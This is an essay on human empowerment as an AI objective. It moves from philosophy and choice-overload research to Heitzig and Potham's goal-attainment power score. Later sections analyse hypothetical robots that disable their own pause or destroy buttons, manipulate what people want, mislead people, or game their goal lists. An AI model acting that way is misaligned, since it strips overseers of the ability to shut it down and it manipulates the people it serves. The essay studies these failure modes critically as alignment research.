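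Options can also be insurance against a change of mind. The economist David Kreps modelled this in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979). A person first chooses an option set, then learns their own tastes, and only then chooses from the set. The value of a set *A* is

*V*(*A*) = sum over *s* of *p*ₛ × max over *a* in *A* of *u*ₛ(*a*),

where *s* is a possible state of their tastes, *p*ₛ is its probability, and *u*ₛ(*a*) is how much they would then value option *a*.

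Suppose someone is booking a summer holiday in January. There is a 60 per cent chance that by summer she will prefer the mountains and a 40 per cent chance that she will prefer the sea. The place she prefers will be worth 10 to her, and the other 4. Booking the mountains now is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4, or 7.6, and booking the sea is worth 6.4. A ticket that lets her decide in summer is worth 10, so flexibility is worth 2.4 more than the better fixed booking. If she were 95 per cent sure of wanting the mountains, flexibility would add only 0.3.

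In Kreps's model, a larger set is never worse, but it is often no better. If the ticket also covered a second seaside resort that she would never prefer to the first, the ticket's value would stay at 10, while her empowerment would rise from 1 bit to 1.58 bits. An option has insurance value only if the person might come to want it more than the others.

Another reason is that it can matter how people come to live as they do. Foster imagines Jill, a graduate who becomes a teacher. She would have preferred civil engineering, but her society had removed it from her options as unsuitable for women. He argues that we might well evaluate the outcome differently if she had freely chosen the same job. Sen, as Gustafsson recounts, compares two people who are starving. One has no food, while the other could eat but is fasting for religious reasons. Going without food counts as fasting partly because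 the person could eat. Sen considers the second person better off overall, although both end up without food.

On this view, options matter because they help make a person's life their own, and not every option does that. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz describes a man who has fallen into a pit and will spend the rest of his life there. He has enough food, and he can choose whether to eat now or later, or whether to scratch his ear. Raz denies that he is autonomous, because all his choices are trivial. Raz also imagines a woman on a desert island whom a fierce animal hunts day and night. Her choices are momentous, but all of them have to serve her survival. The man in the pit is in much the same position as someone with a panel of useless switches, and more options of that kind would not make his life more his own.

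The philosopher Ian Carter argues in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999) that freedom has a value that does not depend on the value of the particular things we are free to do. If only specific freedoms mattered, such as freedom of speech or movement, we would have little reason to care how much freedom anyone had overall. But people do seem to care about this, and they often object to losing options they had no plans to use.

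Carter's view gives empowerment its best philosophical support, because it explains why an AI might count options regardless of what they are for. But his view is controversial. Gustafsson argues that freedom of choice can't be valuable for its own sake, because such a value would have to satisfy five conditions that contradict one another.

His examples of insurance show how the conditions conflict. A rational person could prefer to buy insurance or to go without it, so a choice between the two should offer better freedom than having to buy it. Adding the option of free insurance can't make that freedom worse. But any rational person would prefer free insurance to the other two options, so having all three offers no better freedom than having to take the free insurance. Together, these comparisons imply that having to take free insurance offers better freedom of choice than having to buy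 it. But neither situation offers any choice, so neither can offer better freedom of choice than the other.

Someone who agrees with Carter could deny that the two inferior options add nothing to free insurance. Empowerment avoids the contradiction in the same way. It is zero bits for either forced outcome, 1 bit for the choice between buying and not buying, and 1.58 bits for all three options together. But the chance to pay for something one could have for free then counts as an improvement, which is a strange result for a theory of freedom and a worse one for a theory of welfare.

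### Choices a person is better off without

In *Is More Choice Better than Less?* (1982), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued that a rational person need not always prefer more choice. Deciding takes time and effort. Having a choice also makes people responsible for the outcome. Once parents can have a fetus tested for a disability, other people can blame them for having a disabled child. People may also face pressure to choose a certain way. If parents could choose the sex of their children, relatives who wanted a boy could push them to have one.

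Another philosopher, David Velleman, gives a milder example in *Against the Right to Die* (1992). If someone invites you to dinner, you can no longer stay at home without turning them down. You might have preferred not to be invited, even though you are free to refuse.

A defender of larger option sets can reply that the invitation, besides adding an option, replaced staying at home with staying at home after a refusal, which you like less. The same reply works for the parents in Dworkin's example, who have lost the option of having a child without anyone holding them responsible for its disability. This preserves the principle that adding options never hurts if everything else stays the same. In practice, everything else rarely stays the same, and a count of outcomes doesn't register the change. You had one possible evening before the invitation and have two afterwards, so your empowerment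 has risen by one bit.

An option can also be dangerous because other people know about it. Robbers have a reason to threaten a night cashier who can open the safe, but not one who can't. An AI maximising her empowerment might withhold the combination to keep her alive, since death would end all her options, but it would not do so merely to spare her the terror of being threatened.

### The jam experiment and its successors

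The best-known evidence that more choice can harm comes from a Californian supermarket, where Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table with either 6 jams or 24. *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice* (Misuraca, Nixon and colleagues, 2024) reports that 60 per cent of passers-by stopped at the larger display and 40 per cent at the smaller one. But only 3 per cent of those who stopped at the larger display bought any jam, compared with 30 per cent at the smaller one. So about 2 of every 100 passers-by bought jam when there were 24 to choose from, and 12 of every 100 did when there were 6.

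Iyengar and Lepper published the experiment in 2000 along with others with similar results. Participants who chose from 30 chocolates enjoyed the process more than those who chose from 6, but found it more difficult and frustrating. They also rated their chocolate lower, at 5.5 out of 7 compared with 6.3 for those who chose from 6. In another experiment, 74 per cent of students handed in an essay when they had 6 topics to choose from, compared with 60 per cent when they had 30.

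These results haven't held up as a general rule. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 comparisons from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. On average, satisfaction or willingness to choose was 0.02 standard deviations lower with the larger assortment (95 per cent confidence interval from 0.12 lower to 0.09 higher). The original jam study had found a drop of 0.77 standard deviations, but Scheibehenne found no such drop when he repeated it with 504 people in an upscale German supermarket.

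An average effect near zero could mean that the number of options rarely matters, or that having more options helps in some situations and harms in others. The individual results varied more than chance would easily explain, and people with expertise or clear prior preferences tended to benefit from larger assortments. Published studies were more likely than unpublished ones to report harm.

*When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman, 2015) analysed 99 observations from 7,202 people. Four conditions made overload more likely: options that were complex to compare, a difficult decision, uncertainty about one's own preferences, and a wish to spend little effort. With these taken into account, the overall effect of assortment size was significant after all.

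In *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, Zhang and Xu (2021) argue that studies disagree because satisfaction rises with the number of options up to a point and then falls, and that this point differs between people and situations. Most experiments compare only two assortments, so their results depend on where the peak lies. If the curve is symmetrical and peaks at 15 options, an experiment comparing 6 jams with 24 would find no difference. With a peak at 10, it would find that the larger set does harm, and with a peak at 20, it would find a benefit. Zhang and Xu conclude that overload does exist, because a relationship that only rose or only fell couldn't have produced the pattern of past results.

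One would expect a peak if comparing options takes effort, and *Reducing cognitive demand fails to mitigate choice overload* introduces the problem this way. Suppose again that each option is worth a random amount between 0 and 1, and that the effort of examining each one subtracts 0.01 from the final value. On average, the best of 6 options is then worth 0.80, the best of 9 is worth 0.81, and the best of 24 is worth only 0.72. With 99 options, the effort cancels the whole gain.

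Someone facing 99 options could avoid overload by looking at 9 and ignoring the rest. Overload therefore occurs only if people find it hard to ignore options or regret not having looked at them. An AI that compared the options for them might remove much of the burden, though they would then have to trust its selection.

At the other end of the curve, the evidence that people benefit from having some choice is more consistent. In *Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions*, an experiment with mental-health exercises, participants offered 4 or 16 exercises appeared more likely to try one than participants offered a single exercise. They were also more satisfied with their decision. Misuraca and colleagues describe a study in which nursing-home residents who could decide small things, such as when to watch a film, did better physically and psychologically. (Staff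 had also encouraged these residents to take responsibility for themselves, so the choices may not explain the whole difference.)

These experiments measure purchases, satisfaction and health, not whether anyone's life as a whole went better, and choosing a jam differs from choosing a career. But they are evidence against treating every doubling of options as an equal gain, as empowerment does. Having four exercises to choose from instead of one adds 2 bits of empowerment, and so does having 24 jams instead of 6.

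### Sen's distinction between capability and welfare

Sen proposed evaluating people's lives by their capabilities instead of their income or satisfaction. A functioning is something a person is or does, such as being well nourished or taking part in community life. A person's capability is the range of combinations of functionings they could achieve. The person who fasts and the person with no food have the same functioning, since both are undernourished, but the first has a greater capability.

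Sen's concept of capability resembles empowerment in that it includes things a person could do but doesn't, but Sen counts only what people value and have reason to value. A thousand switches with no valued use would therefore add nothing to a person's capability. Foster gives nutrition, knowledge and friendship as examples of what counts, and progress in one can't simply be exchanged for progress in another. Some AI researchers have tried to build a formal measure of capability based on which goals a person could attain.

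Sen distinguished capability from welfare. In *Inequality Reexamined* (1992), he describes a doctor who wants to work in a very poor country but can't afford to go. When her income rises, she can either live more comfortably at home or leave. She leaves, and her own life becomes harder. Her capability has increased and she has done what she most wanted to do, yet Sen would say that her wellbeing has fallen.

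The example relies on a distinction between a person's wellbeing and their agency, meaning their pursuit of any goals they have, including goals that concern other people. Someone who thinks welfare is getting what one wants might deny that the doctor is worse off. But Sen's point doesn't depend entirely on her case. People with the same capability can use it well or badly, and a person may not be glad to have more decisions to make. Sen thought capability was important for judging whether a society treats people fairly, which is a different question from how well each of them ends up living.

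An AI that aimed to increase people's capability would still leave them free to make themselves worse off. Many people find that appealing, but it also means we can't measure someone's welfare by how much capability they have.

### Options that nobody uses

Suppose a woman is happily married and will never want a divorce. Whether the option to divorce makes her better off depends on what welfare is.

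On a hedonist view, the option helps her only through its effects on how she feels. She may feel more secure because she knows she could leave, or her husband may treat her better because he knows it too. But if only her feeling of security matters, a false belief that she could leave would be just as good for her, as long as she never found out. A hedonist also has a reason to remove options that cause only worry.

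On a desire theory of welfare, whether an option benefits a person depends on whether she wants it. Many people who don't intend to leave a marriage, a job or a country still want to be able to. On most versions of the theory, a secret change in the law that trapped such a person would frustrate that desire even if she never learned of it. An option she doesn't care about, such as a two-hundredth colour for her account page, adds nothing to her welfare unless she might come to want it.

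Kreps's insurance is relevant to that possibility. An unused option can improve a person's prospects without improving their life. Buying the flexible holiday ticket in January was sensible, but if the traveller goes to the mountains as expected, the seaside option will have satisfied no wish except perhaps a wish for security.

Objective-list theorists who count autonomy as a good can argue that an option may benefit someone who never thinks about it. Because the woman could divorce, staying married is something she does rather than something imposed on her, and this may be good for her. But this kind of autonomy depends mainly on having decent alternatives to one's current life, and having many of them adds little. For example, the religious person is fasting only if they could eat, but a hundred more dishes would not make it more of a fast.

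## Does counting attainable goals repair the objective?

Empowerment counts options that nobody wants, so one possible repair is to count only the things a person might want and could get.

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham proposed a score of this kind in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, released in August 2025. A year later they derived a revised version from axioms in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. Both papers draw on Sen's work on capabilities and describe an AI system, which they call a robot, that never tries to learn what anyone actually wants. The robot has a list of goals a person might have, called the goal family, and a model of how the person would behave under each goal.

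### From goals to bits

For each goal *g* in the family, let *C*(*g*) be the probability that the person would attain it if they pursued it, multiplied by a discount factor slightly below 1 for every step this takes. The person's goal-attainment power is

*I* = log₂ [sum over *g* of *C*(*g*)^ζ],

where ζ is a number greater than 1. Someone who can immediately attain any of *k* goals for certain has log₂ *k* bits.

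Raising each probability to a power ζ above 1 rewards reliability. Suppose one person can choose between two goals and attain either for certain, while another can choose between two coin tosses, each of which decides between two different goals. The second person can then attain each of four goals with a probability of one half. If ζ were 1, both sums would be 2 and both people would have 1 bit. With ζ at 2, the first person still has 1 bit, but each of the second person's four goals adds a quarter, so the second person has log₂ 1, or zero bits.

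Heitzig and Potham favour a ζ of 2, partly because it makes the scale symmetrical. Someone who can attain any of four goals for certain has 2 bits, and someone for whom pure chance picks one of the four has −2 bits. (The 2026 paper normally requires every state of the world to belong to some goal. A person has then always attained at least one goal already, so the score can't fall below zero. The figures here leave that goal out.)

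This score avoids both failures that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved for other measures. If the goal family contains only the four rooms off the hallway, a person with free switches and locked doors can attain none of the goals, so the robot opens the doors. If someone swaps the wires on the drinks machine, the chance of getting the right drink falls from 90 per cent to zero, so the score falls too. The robot also has a reason to tell a person in a locked room the door code, since this raises their power from almost zero to 1 bit if staying and leaving are the only goals.

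### How many options would the robot offer?

Suppose a robot can offer someone any number of options, each of which attains a different goal. A robot maximising empowerment would offer as many as possible. Heitzig and Potham's robot would stop at some point, because it models the person as someone who sometimes makes mistakes.

In the model, a person is e^β times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular other option. (Here β measures how accurately someone chooses, not how much weight they give the future.) Their chance of getting what they want is therefore

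e^β / (e^β + *k* − 1).

Their power is the logarithm of *k* times this chance raised to the power ζ. A longer menu attains more goals but makes each one harder to pick correctly. Setting the derivative with respect to *k* to zero shows that the two effects balance when e^β + *k* − 1 = ζ*k*, so the best number of options is

*k* = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1).

With β at 3 and ζ at 2, this is about 19.

| Options | Chance of getting the one they want | Goal-attainment power | Empowerment |
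|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87% | 1.60 bits | 2 bits |
| 10 | 69% | 2.25 bits | 3.32 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits | 4.25 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 bits | 6.64 bits |
| 1,000 | 2% | −1.36 bits | 9.97 bits |

The highest-scoring menu has 19 options, and someone choosing from it gets the wrong one almost half the time. More careful choosers fare no better, because with ζ at 2 the robot lengthens their menu until they too succeed only about half the time. Raising ζ to 3 would cut the first chooser's menu to about 10 options and raise the success rate to 69 per cent. If ζ were 1, each extra option would raise the score a little, so there would be no best length.

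The result covers mistakes but not the effort or regret that may explain choice overload in experiments. It also assumes that every wrong option is equally tempting. A robot could make a long menu easier to use by sorting it, and Heitzig and Potham point out that their objective would give the robot a reason to make people's choices more accurate.

### Checking an order before obeying it

A robot that allows for human error also has a reason to check orders. Suppose someone wants it to do either A or B but makes a mistake 10 per cent of the time, both when ordering and when confirming. If they don't confirm the order, the process starts again. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the discounted chance of the right result is 0.891 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation, and 0.958 if it asks for two, so it asks once. An empowerment maximiser would have no reason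 to ask, because its formula does not include human error.

The robot would also commit itself to predictable behaviour, for instance by labelling a button and always doing what the label says, because people can plan better when they know how it will respond. The 2025 version strengthens this incentive by assuming that people expect the robot to take the worst action it hasn't ruled out.

The confirmation example assumes that the robot optimizes only the person's power at the moment they give the order. A robot that looks further ahead may still hoard options, as the lunar lander shows. Suppose landing is one of the player's four attainable goals, and a player who has landed can attain nothing else. With the simplest settings, Heitzig and Potham's formula adds a penalty at each step of 1 divided by the number of attainable goals. The penalty is 1/4 while the player is free to land, 1/3 if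 the robot forbids landing, and 1 at every step after landing.

If the robot's discount factor is 0.99, forbidding landing gives a lower total penalty unless the player's chance of landing at each step is below about 1 in 790. The threshold for an empowerment maximiser was 1 in 380, so this robot would be more obstructive. The formula is designed to avoid periods of very low power, and it counts life after landing as such a period. Heitzig and Potham don't discuss this case, and the result depends on how the designer models the landing. If the robot's model ended when the player landed, there would be no later penalties and the robot would allow landing.

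### Limits on maximisation

Heitzig and Potham expect their score to miss some important aspects of power, so they don't want the robot to maximize it. The robot chooses partly at random, favoring actions with higher scores. When the strength of this preference is set to 5, an action that scores 1 bit more than another is 32 times as likely to be chosen, and one that scores a tenth of a bit more is 1.4 times as likely.

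This reduces the harm from small errors, because the robot often passes over an action that looks only slightly better, but it does little about large ones. If a faulty model overrates an action by 3 bits, the robot is about 33,000 times as likely to choose it as an equally good action that the model rates correctly. A lower setting would reduce this ratio but would make the robot choose poor actions more often when its model was right.

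### Sharing power among people

Yang and colleagues found that assistants serving one person often disempowered a bystander. Heitzig and Potham's objective covers everyone and gives the most weight to those with the least power. At the simplest setting, each person contributes 1 divided by the number of goals they could attain, adjusted for reliability, and the robot tries to keep the sum low.

Suppose two people each have two options, so each contributes 1/2 to the sum. Leaving one person with only one option raises their contribution to 1. Giving the other person unlimited power would lower that person's contribution only to zero, so the exchange can't lower the sum. But this protection weakens when more people benefit. If leaving one person with only one option gave two other people five options each instead of two, the first person's contribution would rise by 0.5 and the others' would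 fall by a total of 0.6. The sum would fall by 0.1, so the robot would make the exchange.

A parameter ξ, which is 1 in this example, controls how strongly the robot favours the powerless. Heitzig and Potham prove that the robot will not take away a person's last choice, however much up to 2^ξ − 1 others who already have one bit each would gain. Protecting that choice against gains to a million others would require a ξ of about 20. The robot would then ignore almost everyone except the least powerful, whose situation it might be unable to improve.

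Everyone adds to the sum, so leaving someone out also lowers it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* uses a fixed population, where this can't happen. With a changing population, a designer would have to keep counting people after they die, treating them as powerless, or a death could look like an improvement. The paper acknowledges that problems of population ethics, and of who counts as human, are likely to arise on a large scale.

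### A robot that disables its own off switch

Heitzig and Potham also consider a robot that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. Each working button gives the person another choice, worth 1 bit. But the person loses the robot's help while it is paused, and loses that help permanently if they destroy the robot.

Suppose the person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it, and the robot's discount factor is 0.99. The robot leaves the pause button working only if it expects the person to press it at fewer than about 1 in 11 opportunities. If it expects to be paused at 1 in 20 opportunities, the paper's approximate formula implies that it leaves the destroy button working only if it expects the person to use it at fewer than about 1 in 1,000. The more helpful the robot thinks it is, the less willing it is to be switched off. If its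 help were worth 100 bits instead of 10, it would tolerate pauses at only about 1 in 100 opportunities.

Heitzig and Potham reply that it isn't clear whether such behaviour is undesirable, since the robot does this only when its own measure shows an increase in human power. But people most need to be able to destroy a robot when its measurements are wrong, and a robot that overestimates how much it helps would be more likely to disable the button.

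The paper suggests making the robot assume a small chance at each step that it will break down or start trying to minimise people's power. This assumption should discourage the robot from making people dependent on it. It might also make the robot value a working destroy button more, though the paper doesn't calculate whether it would.

The paper's other predictions are hypotheses without formal analysis. The robot might mislead people about one another, as in the fishing village example. It might also gain more power than the people it helps, for instance by making scientific discoveries that only it can understand and use.

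### How attainment is related to empowerment

Whatever its faults as an objective, goal-attainment power offers a guarantee that the other measures don't, because it sets a minimum for them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, prove this with a chain of inequalities. Goal-attainment power sets a minimum for goal revelation, which is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. Goal revelation can't exceed a form of effective empowerment, which is the information that the person's actual behaviour carries into the future. Effective empowerment can't exceed empowerment, which is the maximum of that information over all patterns of behaviour.

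The minimum exists because an observer can usually guess people's goals from the results if people usually attain the goals they pursue. It also requires that the goals are equally likely and that no outcome satisfies two of them. The next inequality holds because a goal can affect the world only through what the person does.

The table applies the chain to the earlier examples, with ζ at 1 and a person who pursues each goal by a fixed plan.

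| Situation | Minimum set by attainment | Goal revelation | Effective empowerment | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four doors that work 70% of the time | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Drinks machine, wired correctly | 0.53 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Drinks machine, wires swapped | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Seven free switches, doors locked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

All figures are in bits. The four quantities are equal in the doors example, but in the last two rows the person can't attain their goal despite having high empowerment or revealing the goal clearly. Only high goal-attainment power guarantees that the other quantities are substantial.

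Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also derive a minimum for goal revelation that a company could estimate from records of people using its product. Suppose there are ten possible goals, users attain their intended goal in 80 per cent of sessions, and an average session satisfies one goal, intended or not. Chance alone would satisfy a given goal 10 per cent of the time. From these two rates, the formula gives a minimum of 1.97 bits, out of a possible 3.32. The researchers propose this measure for monitoring whether users are losing power, not for training, because rewarding a system on its own measurement would corrupt the measurement.

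A simulation of 1,000 random environments compared the measures in ordinary cases. Each environment had 50 states in which a person chose among eight actions with five possible outcomes, all of which counted as goals. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497, and the minimum set by attainment 0.274. The same state scored highest on both empowerment and goal revelation in 57.8 per cent of environments, but on both goal revelation and the attainment minimum in only 41.8 per cent.

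The paper's comparison of this to a coin flip understates the agreement, because two random picks from 50 states would match only 2 per cent of the time. Many of the disagreements were narrow. The state with the highest attainment minimum was, on average, at the 96th percentile for goal revelation. But these environments made agreement more likely. Every outcome was a goal, so there was no useless control for an empowerment maximiser to pursue, and nobody had swapped any wires. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim that any of the measures is a safe objective by itself.

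### Which goals belong on the list?

Counting goals solves the problem of the seven switches only because someone has already decided that entering a room is a possible goal and arranging the switches isn't. An appendix to *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* suggests avoiding such decisions by making every possible state of the world a goal. A separate list of goals could distort the result, for instance by dividing one kind of goal into many more variations than another.

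But if every state is a goal, the useless switches count again. This follows from a result Heitzig and Potham prove, though they do not draw the conclusion themselves. For a perfectly rational person making a single choice, if every outcome is a goal and ζ is 1, goal-attainment power is at least as large as empowerment. When the results of every action are certain, the two are equal whatever ζ is, because 1 raised to any power is 1.

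Suppose the robot again chooses between the switches and the doors, and the person has three steps. If only final states count, the switches score 6 bits and the doors 2.32, the same as their empowerment. With Heitzig and Potham's discount factor of 0.99 per step and ζ set to 2, the scores fall only slightly, to 5.93 and 2.30. The robot still frees the switches and locks the doors, as an empowerment maximiser would.

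Allowing for human error limits this problem but doesn't remove it. If a person has a β of 3, the robot would not offer them a panel with a million arrangements, because they would hardly ever produce the one they wanted. But by the same menu formula, a panel with 19 useless arrangements gives that person 2.40 bits, while four useful rooms give 1.60, so the robot would still choose the panel.

The 2025 paper had warned against treating single states as goals, partly because the score would then depend on how finely the robot's model describes the world. If the model began to record whether a lamp was on, and the person could switch it independently of everything else, the number of attainable goals would double and the person's measured power would rise by 1 bit, although nothing in the room had changed.

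The same paper tested the objective in a small grid where a locked door kept a person from the square they wanted to reach. The robot didn't know which square this was, but in all five training runs it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. The goal family contained every open square, which worked because this person cared about position. If the family had also included every arrangement of a panel of switches, the robot might have scored higher by making more of those arrangements attainable than by unlocking the door.

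To exclude the switches, a designer has to know something about what people care about. Heitzig and Potham suggest taking the possible goals from large language models, which contain a lot of information about what people in general want. The designer would probably learn from them that people want to enter rooms more often than they want a particular pattern of switches. The robot wouldn't need data about any one person, so it would need much less knowledge than one that had to infer an individual's wishes. But it would no longer be neutral about what matters, and it could miss a goal that few people have written about.

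The level of detail in the list of goals would remain a problem even if every goal were genuine. Suppose a company lists 200 colours for an account page as 200 separate goals and closing the account as one. Customers who can choose any colour and close their account score log₂ 201 bits. Removing the option to close it lowers the score by only 0.007 bits. If all the colours counted as one goal, removing that option would lower the score by 1 bit.

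Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot maximising goal-attainment power could exploit the measure by influencing which goals are on its list. They say a companion manuscript examines this problem and a possible repair, but the manuscript does not appear to be publicly available. Heitzig and Potham worry that training could produce convenient but inaccurate goal lists. A company that writes the list itself is also tempted to make it convenient rather than accurate, even if its robot cannot influence the list.

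### Weighting goals by probability

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* ends by suggesting a middle course, in which the robot gradually learns how likely people are to have each goal. If *p*(*g*) is that probability, the score becomes

*I* = log₂ [sum over *g* of *p*(*g*) × *C*(*g*)^ζ].

The highest possible score is now zero, reached when the person is certain to be able to attain whatever goal they turn out to have. Suppose the robot assigns a 99 per cent probability to the goal being one of the four rooms and 1 per cent to its being one of the switch arrangements. Opening the doors then scores at least −0.01 bits, while freeing the switches scores at most −6.6 bits. The robot therefore opens the doors, even though the switches offer far more outcomes.

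This resembles Kreps's account of flexibility, in which an option is valuable to the extent that someone might later want it. It also avoids rewarding long lists of trivial variations, as long as their total probability is small. Heitzig and Potham note that a designer could choose how quickly the robot learns and forgets. A robot that never learned would protect all the goals on its list equally, while one that learned quickly would act like an assistant, serving the goal it inferred the person had.

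The objective protects unlikely choices less as the robot becomes more confident about what the person wants. If the robot believes there is a 97 per cent chance that someone wants the kitchen and a 1 per cent chance for each of three other rooms, locking those three rooms lowers the objective by only 0.04 bits. If all four rooms were equally likely, locking three would lower it by 2 bits. A person may rarely want to leave a marriage or close an account, but may need to be able to when they do. A designer could give such goals a minimum weight, but would then have to decide which goals deserve it.

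Learned weights also give the robot a reason to change what the person wants. Suppose someone is equally likely to want the kitchen or the study, and the study is locked. Their score is −1 bit. Unlocking the study raises it to zero, and persuading them to want the kitchen 95 per cent of the time raises it to −0.07. If persuasion is easier, the robot may prefer it. With a fixed list of equally weighted goals, the robot would gain nothing directly by changing which goal the person wanted.

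*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* argues that this difficulty affects most proposals for AI systems that help people achieve their goals. People's goals are partly undetermined and open to influence, and it is hard to find a principled line between good advice and manipulation. The robot can't avoid the problem by learning a person's goals more accurately, because it could manipulate the person and then correctly estimate what they want.

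Calculating the weights before the robot meets anyone and keeping them fixed would remove the reward for manipulation. But the robot would still protect people's old goals, even those they had abandoned for good reasons. One compromise would be to update the weights only from people who have had no contact with the robot, though this would become harder if nearly everyone used the same system.

Heitzig and Potham also describe a robot that uses its measure of power as a constraint instead of an objective. The robot would do what its user asked, but only in ways that did not reduce people's total power in the long run. It would then have no reason to build ever larger panels of switches. But if the goal family included useless arrangements, the robot could still lock a door and make up the lost power by installing a few switches.
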